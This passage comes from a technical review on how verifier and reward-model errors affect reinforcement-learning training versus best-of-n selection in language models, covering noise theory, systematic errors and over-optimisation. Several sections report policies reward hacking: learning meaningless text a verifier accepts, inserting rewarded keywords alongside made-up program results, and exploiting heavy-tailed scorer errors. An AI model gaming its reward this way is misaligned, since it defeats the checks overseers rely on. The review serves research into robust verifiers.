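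This dilemma mostly disappears for best-of-n. As long as full solutions get the highest score, a partial solution is never chosen over a full one. Partial credit only affects which answer is returned when no sample is fully correct, and in that case a half-right answer is usually better than a randomly chosen one.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

Shang and colleagues' theory covers one prompt, but a real update adds up the gradients from hundreds of prompts. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) show in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that errors on different prompts can cancel in that sum. They studied a reward that needs no answer key and gives an output 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group. On some prompts that answer is wrong, so training rewards a mistake.

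In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, this happened on 76 prompts. The batch update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82% of them, according to the gradients. Wilson and colleagues found that, in batches of realistic size, more than 99% of the change in a prompt's output comes from the gradients of other prompts. If the errors on different prompts point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of prompts, while the shared signal grows in proportion to that number.

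Errors that follow a common rule do not cancel out. The table compares several rewards with the true reward on the same outputs of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A similarity of 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as it would with the true reward, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

| Reward | Outputs with the wrong reward | Similarity to the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 7.5% | 1.00 |
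| Labels flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Labels flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| More labels flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The value of 1.01 reflects estimation error. The length rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, so its errors favored shorter responses on every prompt. Random and length-based flips at 20.4% would have the same agreement with a better verifier, the measure examined in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

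In reranking, scoring errors on different prompts don't cancel out, because the answer to each prompt depends only on the scores for that prompt. If a system returns the most common answer to a prompt and that answer is wrong, correct votes on other prompts can't fix it.

Scoring errors that cancel within each update can still do harm over a whole run. Training for 20 steps with the most common answer as the label raised the model's majority-vote accuracy over 64 samples on MATH-500 from 75% to 77%. Training on the true labels raised it to 85%. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from successive steps were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than chance would predict, but they did not establish what caused the accuracy gap.

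## How do false accepts and false rejects affect training compared with selection?

A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can accept a wrong output (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). Selection returns one of the accepted outputs, so it depends mostly on what fraction of those are correct. Training also uses the rejections, since it lowers the probability of rejected outputs. A verifier with reliable rejections but unreliable acceptances can therefore be more useful for training than for selection.

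### Random errors shrink the training signal

Rad and colleagues start with a verifier whose errors are random. It accepts each correct output with probability T and each wrong one with probability F, whatever else the output contains. The average reward is then the acceptance rate from the best-of-n formula, a = Tp + F(1 − p), where p is the share of the policy's outputs that are correct.

A policy gradient subtracts this average from every reward. Correct outputs earn T on average and wrong ones earn F, so their average advantages are

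correct outputs: T − a = J(1 − p)

wrong outputs: F − a = −Jp

where J = T − F is Youden's J. A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the expected push on every output by J. With a J of 0.5, training moves in the right direction at half the speed. At zero the expected push vanishes, and below zero training makes wrong outputs more likely.

Group normalisation also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is σ = √(a(1 − a)) for rewards of 0 and 1. Rad and colleagues show that this makes the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong outputs J/σ. False accepts and false rejects change σ as well as J, so two verifiers with the same J can train a policy at different speeds.

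### Two verifiers with the same J

Suppose verifier 1 accepts half of the correct outputs and no wrong ones, while verifier 2 accepts all the correct outputs and half of the wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.5. In the table, best-of-16 picks at random among the accepted outputs, or among all 16 if the verifier accepts none.

| Share of outputs correct | Measure | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
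| 20% | Accepted outputs that are correct | 100% | 33% |
| 20% | Accuracy of best-of-16 | 84% | 33% |
| 20% | Training gap, mean subtracted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | Training gap, group-normalised | 1.67 | 1.02 |
| 80% | Accepted outputs that are correct | 100% | 89% |
| 80% | Accuracy of best-of-16 | 100% | 89% |
| 80% | Training gap, mean subtracted | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | Training gap, group-normalised | 1.02 | 1.67 |

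Verifier 1 is better for selection in both cases. For normalised training, it is better when 20% of the outputs are correct and worse when 80% are. The two gaps are equal, at 1.15, when half of the outputs are correct.

The order reverses because most errors come from whichever kind of output is more common. When most outputs are wrong, two thirds of the outputs verifier 2 accepts are wrong. When most outputs are correct, two thirds of the outputs verifier 1 rejects are correct, while verifier 2 rejects only wrong outputs.

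These gaps assume very large groups. In groups of 16 with 20% of outputs correct, verifier 1 accepts no outputs 19% of the time, and those groups give the policy no training signal. At this group size, the expected gaps are about 1.4 for verifier 1 and 1.0 for verifier 2, so verifier 1 still has the larger gap.

Real verifiers can also have similar values of J but very different acceptances. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured several verifiers on outputs from Qwen3-4B. The last column below follows from the verifiers' error rates.

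| Verifier and benchmark | Wrong outputs accepted | Accepted outputs that are wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.91 |
| Public tests, TACO | 12.1% | 64.5% | 0.88 |
| Format and constraint checks, ZebraLogic | 65.2% | 73.0% | 0.35 |
| The model checking its own answers, OlympiadBench | 87.5% | 46.3% | 0.12 |

The public tests for the two programming benchmarks have almost the same J. But on TACO the model rarely writes a correct program, so most of the accepted programs are wrong even though the tests reject 88% of wrong programs. A system that returned an accepted program at random would usually fail.

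In the last row, 96% of the answers the model rejects are wrong, but its J is still low because it rejects only one wrong answer in eight.

### False accepts usually cost more early in training

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They used the full test suites' verdicts as ground truth and flipped them at random, with separate rates for correct and wrong programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table gives its accuracy after two epochs, averaged over five runs.

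| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and almost stopped solving problems when J was slightly negative. At a J of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points when the only errors were false rejects and 1.8 points when the only errors were false accepts.

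J/σ predicts this order. If every problem had the starting success rate of 12.8%, the normalised gap would be 1.56 with false rejects and 0.68 with false accepts. In the groups of eight that the experiment used, the two values are closer, at about 0.75 and 0.60, because a verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs would accept no programs in 73% of the groups.

The paper's formula for late training predicts the opposite of its experimental result. If the verifier makes only false accepts, the share of wrong outputs eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false rejects, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. The paper cites these rates in support of its result, but they favour the verifier that did worse. The mismatch probably arises because the experiment ended with success rates below 21%, far from the late stage that the formula describes.

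Two other papers injected each kind of error separately. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task where an exact verifier is easy to write.

| Experiment | J with errors | No errors | False rejects only | False accepts only |
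|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, 1.5B model | 0.9 | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.8% |
| Egashira and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.5 | 85.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B | 0.5 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 87.4% |

False accepts did more harm in the first two rows, but false rejects did more harm for OLMo3-7B. Both arithmetic models started at about 20% accuracy and finished at 80% or more, so they spent part of their training at accuracies where false rejects should do more harm. OLMo's result fits this prediction but Qwen's does not, though a difference of two points could be chance.

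### Random false accepts limit selection more than training

With verifier 2 and a policy that is right 20% of the time, selection accuracy cannot exceed 33%, however many outputs are drawn. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, training has no such limit if J is positive. Each update makes correct outputs a little more common, and the next group comes from the improved policy. Accuracy eventually approaches 100% as long as the policy sometimes produces a correct output, and noise changes only how quickly this happens.

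A KL penalty again limits how accurate the policy can become. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a correct output by e^(J/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. With β at 0.2, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy would end at 97% with a perfect verifier and at 75% with a J of 0.5. More training would not close this gap, because the penalty offsets the weaker reward at a lower accuracy. For random errors, J is the only property of the verifier that affects this limit, so the limit is the same for verifiers 1 and 2.

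The theory also assumes that the verifier's errors don't depend on which wrong output it checks. Suppose instead that verifier 2 always accepts the same half of the wrong outputs. Those outputs earn the same reward of 1 as correct ones, so the reward doesn't favor correct outputs over them. Dorner and colleagues' equivalence between ideal training and rejection sampling then applies, and training to the optimum with a vanishing KL penalty would produce a policy that is right 33% of the time.

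A real policy may never reach that optimum, because it would have to learn which wrong outputs the scorer accepts. This is very hard if those outputs have nothing in common, and the false accepts then probably act much like random errors. But if the outputs share a feature, the policy can learn to produce it.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic if it depends on properties of the prompt or output other than correctness. They built such errors into their arithmetic verifier and trained each model for up to 500 steps with DAPO. The table gives accuracy on new problems after training.

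| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The false rejects only delayed training, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A reranker could not recover this way, because its policy is fixed. If that policy almost always answers in English, the verifier would reject nearly all of its correct answers, regardless of the number of samples.

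When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from and its accuracy plateaued.

The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. Models trained on keyword A added it to otherwise normal solutions. Keyword B tended to appear when the model wrote program code and then made up its result, so rewarding the keyword also rewarded that behaviour, and accuracy collapsed.

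Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs with a given feature would have under a perfect verifier. They trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-token phrase that the verifier always accepted. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to plateaus if it was positive. Rare phrases usually had less influence. They tended to disappear during training if their conditional advantage was negative, but could spread along with correct solutions if it was positive.

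A made-up example shows why J does not predict such a collapse. Suppose 5% of a policy's outputs are wrong but contain a feature that the verifier always accepts. The other 95% are honest attempts, of which 20% are correct, and the verifier judges them perfectly. It accepts all correct outputs and about 6% of wrong ones, so J is about 0.94.

This verifier is quite good for selection, since a randomly chosen accepted output is correct 79% of the time, compared with 19% without the verifier. In training, outputs with the feature earn a reward of 1, while honest attempts earn 0.2 on average. Correct attempts also earn 1, but repeating a feature is usually easier to learn than getting the sums right. If the policy does learn the feature, J falls towards zero as accuracy collapses but stays positive throughout. The rule that a positive J leads to learning therefore holds only for errors that the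 policy can't learn to trigger.

If the verifier accepted the feature only half the time, outputs with it would earn an average reward of 0.5. Honest attempts would earn more once they succeeded more than half the time. This may explain another of Egashira and colleagues' results. When they made the keyword B error occur 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen run started to collapse but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was almost as fast as with a perfect verifier.

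However, a lower error rate does not always make a verifier safer for training. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the true value, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. The paper suggests that it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

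The outcome also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced keyword B during training, so the error that ruined the other two models did not harm it.

### A better verifier that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found similar behaviour in verifiers that people use in practice. They first tested rule-based verifiers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because of the format. They rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models.

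To recover these answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck every rejected answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined verdicts and took the best checkpoint of each run. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the recheck added.

They then fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct ones it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. It improved on both kinds of error, so it should have been better for selecting among a fixed policy's outputs.

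The verifier did worse in training. After about 450 steps, its rewards rose sharply while those from GPT-4o, which served as the ground truth, did not. The policy had learned to produce some kinds of meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, and later ones were much worse. The test answers came from models that had not trained against this verifier, so the test did not measure how the verifier would respond to text that only a trained policy would produce.

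The original small model never led to reward hacking in these runs, although it accepted many of the deceptive answers the researchers wrote to test it. The researchers suggest that the policy was too weak to find the small model's flaws. A different verifier, which returned a verdict without writing out reasoning, rejected almost all of these answers. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of the GPT-4o reward throughout training. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of verifier when rules are not enough.

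### Incomplete tests that did little harm

Software tests often accept wrong programs too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much this harms training, using 250 programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The experiment was preregistered, with its main comparisons and criteria fixed in advance. One group of models trained on the original tests, about three per task, and another trained on a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

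The first comparison used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Rewards were 8.4 percentage points higher with the original tests, partly because those tests accepted some wrong programs. On new tasks, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points.

The share of rewards that went to falsely accepted programs also stayed about the same during training, at 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth either, though the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise in one of them.

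These false accepts were systematic because the same tests accept the same wrong program every time. They were probably less harmful than those in the arithmetic experiments because the policy had no single trick to learn. On the task with the most confirmed false accepts, all 55 wrong programs were different. The models also made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and a scan for signs of reward hacking found none.

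The larger set of tests also had errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and only 48% were clearly wrong. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect verifiers, and the harm from real bugs could differ from the measured gap. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might find a trick that these did not.

For selection, the false accepts would matter more, because errors on different tasks don't cancel out.

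### Learning only from rejections

A training algorithm can avoid rewarding false accepts by learning only from rejections. Xu and colleagues developed such a method for tests and constraint checks, where a failure proves that the output is wrong but a pass does not prove that it is correct.

The NOPO method lowers the probability of rejected outputs. The push weakens once an output has become less likely than it was under the original model. NOPO multiplies the push by the share of the group that the verifier accepted, so a group with no accepted outputs has no effect. It uses acceptances only for this scaling and never directly raises the probability of an accepted output.

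The researchers trained on five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics. They measured how often at least one of 16 answers was correct.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9% | 48.3% | 52.1% |

NOPO did better than GRPO in nine of the ten comparisons behind these averages. The measure may overstate NOPO's advantage for a user who sees only one answer, because a policy that keeps its answers varied is more likely to include a correct one among 16.

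Discarding rejected outputs helps selection but isn't enough, because the system must still return one of the outputs that remain. With the TACO tests, almost two thirds of the remaining outputs would be wrong.

### Is noise tolerable or destructive?

Papers seem to disagree about how much verifier error is tolerable in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that most of the disagreement disappears when the kinds of error are considered separately.

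Some of the most optimistic results come from experiments with random errors. Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewards that were reversed for 40% of the questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when it was trained on correct rewards. The average J over all questions was 0.2, so the theory predicts slow learning in the right direction. When the rewards were reversed for half of the questions, J was zero and the model did not learn.

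Zhu and Kang (2026) called noisy data "destructive", but the noise they studied consisted of wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. A verifier using such a reference rewards an error the model already tends to make. Accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all were. Correcting the gradient for known error rates, which can help with random errors, did not help here.

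Random errors can also harm training. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found accuracy losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, either of which can cause a model that learns more slowly to finish with lower accuracy. The runs also left out clipping, and a short test suggested that restoring it would recover about six points.

Some results remain hard to explain with J. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3 to 4.7 points. Based on J, the individual errors should have done less harm because they were rarer.

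Gupta and Joshi also note that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### Why did random rewards improve Qwen models?

The heavy use of Qwen is a particular problem because some Qwen models improve even when rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement.

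Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, increases and decreases in probability cancel out on average, but clipping can remove more of one than the other. If the limit on a relative increase is 20%, a token with a probability of 90% never reaches it, because it can rise by only 11% before it is certain, but a rare token can easily reach it. Training therefore tends to favour what the model already does often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes reasoning that resembles program code, which may help it solve mathematics problems.

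Wu and colleagues instead suspect that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 55% of MATH-500, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Chen and colleagues disagree with the clipping explanation. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and report gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family. They think the original model's strength matters more. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause remains unsettled.

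An improvement after training is weak evidence that a verifier is informative, unless training the same model with random rewards does clearly worse. In best-of-n selection, however, picking by random scores is as accurate on average as drawing a single output, so any reliable gain in accuracy must come from information in the scores.

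## What happens when a scorer is optimised hard?

Optimising too hard against an imperfect scorer can make outputs worse even as their scores rise. This is called over-optimisation, and it can happen when best-of-n uses a large n or when a training run is long. Researchers had often seen this before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

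### The first scaling curves

Human labels for such a study would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

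With both methods, the small model's score kept rising while the ground-truth reward rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the ground-truth reward well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where over-optimisation has cancelled half the gain that α alone would give. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

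The researchers found these formulas by trying different curve shapes, not by deriving them. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β in both methods. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by delaying the decline. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its ground-truth reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

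Of the two methods, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, to achieve the same gain. It also moved the policy further before the decline began. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, since a policy can change in many ways that do not affect its reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially gave less ground-truth reward for a given score, but it peaked higher.

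In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the policy's score at a given KL divergence but not its ground-truth reward. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as stopping the run would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. These policies also over-optimise. The reinforcement learning formula fits their win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The difference between the two formulas may therefore be weak evidence of how training and selection differ in general.

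Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives one from a simple model in which the true qualities of outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M outputs, and only a fraction p of them are possible answers to a given prompt. Even someone who knew the true quality of all those answers could do no better than pick the best one. The gain over the starting policy is therefore at most

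σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit. Better data raises it only slowly, since squaring the number of relevant comparisons increases it by about 41%.

The experiments described earlier, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit this pattern well. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest best-of-n gain, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The theory explains why the gain stops growing but not why it later falls.

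### How selection favours errors

Suppose true quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Best-of-16 then returns an output with an average score of 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25. The other half of the score is error, because a lucky error can get an output selected as easily as high quality can.

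Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal errors. The share of a high score that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This effect makes the score overstate quality, but a higher score still means higher quality on average, so only a different kind of error can make quality decline.

Now suppose a second scorer is exactly right for 99% of outputs but adds a huge bonus to the other 1%, whatever their quality. The bonuses vary so much in size that the output with the largest one always scores highest. The table shows the average true quality of the output that best-of-n returns.

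| n | Normal errors on all outputs | Huge errors on 1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The second scorer is better for small n. At n = 1,000, some output almost always has a huge bonus, so best-of-n does no better than a random draw.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The second scorer imitates a heavy-tailed error, one whose chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study such errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

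One of their theorems covers accepting only outputs that score above a threshold, as rejection sampling does. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted outputs eventually falls back to that of a random output as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

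Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting a scorer's errors during training. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. It could get the same gain at 0.0003 nats by producing scores above a million once in 100,000 outputs. If these high scores come from errors, the policy's average score rises while its true quality barely changes.

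The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would increase both the score and the KL divergence, and that quality might still improve. They think failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a set value.

Best-of-n can't inflate the average score as easily, because it makes no output more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-n's average score grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ) for a broad family of errors, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The paper also shows that training has a similar protection if the penalty uses Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an output's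 probability more than KL divergence does. The chi-squared penalty in the pessimistic version of best-of-n is closely related. But a limit on the score doesn't guarantee quality. In the table above, best-of-1,000 gains nothing even though its KL divergence is under 6 nats.

Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above average and was extremely unlikely under the policy. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence from the policy. However, the tests measured scores, not errors, and the favourable theorems assume that errors are independent of quality. The researchers doubt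 that this assumption holds in practice.

Light-tailed errors can also cause a decline if wrong answers have more variable scores than correct ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works this out for normally distributed scores. Correct answers have the higher mean, μc, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σw. Best-of-n then improves at first and later gets worse, with the highest-scoring wrong answer catching up at roughly

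n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, the formula gives an n of about 23. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, n is about 270,000. The formula only roughly estimates where the decline starts, but it shows that a small change in the spread of scores can determine whether anyone ever sees one.

The same scorer can cause similar failures in selection and idealised training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effects of best-of-n selection and exponential tilting, an idealised form of training, exactly for a policy with five possible outputs. With one flawed scorer, true reward peaked at 0.68 under best-of-n and 0.67 under tilting, then fell as a bad output came to dominate. With another scorer, which overrated an output that was already common, both methods lowered true reward from the start.

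### Errors at the top matter in training too

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues calculate how much each scoring error matters at the optimum of KL-regularised training. Rank the starting policy's outputs by score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let q(u) be the true quality of the output at that position, also measured as a percentile. Average true quality after training is then

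∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Because quality is a percentile, this average is also the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy.

The weight e^(u/β) grows exponentially with the score. At β = 0.1, the highest-scoring output has 148 times the weight of the median one, and the top 10% of outputs have 63% of the total weight. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.3 nats, the same as for best-of-9, which returns an output from the top 10% 61% of the time. At this divergence, training and selection depend almost equally on the top of the ranking.

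Zhang and colleagues used the formula to simulate scorers that reverse part of the true ranking. When the errors were at the top, results looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as it grew. When the scorer ranked only the top 10% correctly, the win rate quickly approached the best possible at moderate divergence. The formula gives these win rates for three scorers, two of which reverse the order of all the outputs that they do not rank correctly:

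| KL divergence (nats) | All outputs ranked correctly | Only the top 10% | Only the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 66% | 45% | 60% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 64% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 84% | 55% |
| 2.9 | 98% | 97% | 52% |

A scorer for training therefore needs well-separated scores, which affect how fast the policy moves, and accuracy at the top of the ranking, which affects how good the policy can become in a long training run. In a short run that stays close to the starting policy, the rest of the ranking matters more, as the first row shows.

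### Do the assumptions hold?

The formula applies to scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and other distributions change the weights. A 0/1 verifier, for example, gives every accepted output the same weight, so their order has no effect. Measuring quality in percentiles is harmless for win rates, but it can hide large differences in value. The best answer in a thousand may be far more useful than the tenth best, although their percentiles are almost equal.

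A more serious assumption is that the score depends only on true quality. Real scorers also react to length, style and particular phrases. Suppose a scorer ranks outputs correctly, except that one in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score. These bad outputs would make up 5% of the optimal policy's answers at β = 0.02 and 63% at β = 0.001. To be right about the top 10%, a scorer must therefore keep bad outputs out of it as well as rank the good ones correctly.

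The formula also describes the exact optimum, which real training may never reach. As the earlier example of a mediocre output showed, a policy can get stuck because of scores in the middle of the range. The 10% figure applies only at moderate KL divergence. At 10 nats, most of the weight would be on the top 0.002% of the starting policy's outputs, so a developer would need hundreds of thousands of samples per prompt to test the scorer there. Real training runs probably depend on a less extreme part of the ranking, because some of their KL divergence comes from changes unrelated to the score.

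### Rubrics that separate excellent answers

The starting policy rarely writes excellent answers, so it is hard to train a scorer to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues got such answers from stronger models and used them to improve rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, compared two answers, and revised the rubric to capture how they differed. The answers came from a good model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), a great one (Gemini 2.5 Pro), or a diverse set of strong models.

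The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each set of rubrics, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. The win rates in the table show how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubric's preference matched GPT-4.1's on pairs of strong answers and on pairs of weak ones.

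| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

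Replacing one good pair with one great pair made the rubrics more accurate on strong answers and slightly less accurate on weak ones, and win rates rose by three to four points in every domain. In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with a single pair peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained with four diverse pairs declined much later.

Accuracy on strong answers does not fully explain the win rates, since the rubrics in the last row had the highest win rates but not the highest accuracy on those answers. The accuracy figures count ties as errors, which is why some are below 50%. Better rubrics may have helped partly by separating tied answers, since a group of answers with identical scores gives GRPO no training signal. GPT-4.1 deliberately both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, to rule out disagreement between annotator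 and judge, so the win rates don't show how much people would have preferred the new answers.

### Training changes what the scorer has to judge

A test of the scorer on the starting policy's outputs stays valid for best-of-n at the same n, but it can become outdated during training as the policy starts to produce outputs that were rare or absent in the test.

Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit. A policy trained on its scores can then write answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think errors on unfamiliar outputs caused most of the decline in their experiments, including the decline in best-of-n. Best-of-n with a very large n also picks outputs unlike those the reward model learned from,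 but someone has to choose that n, whereas training drifts further with every update.

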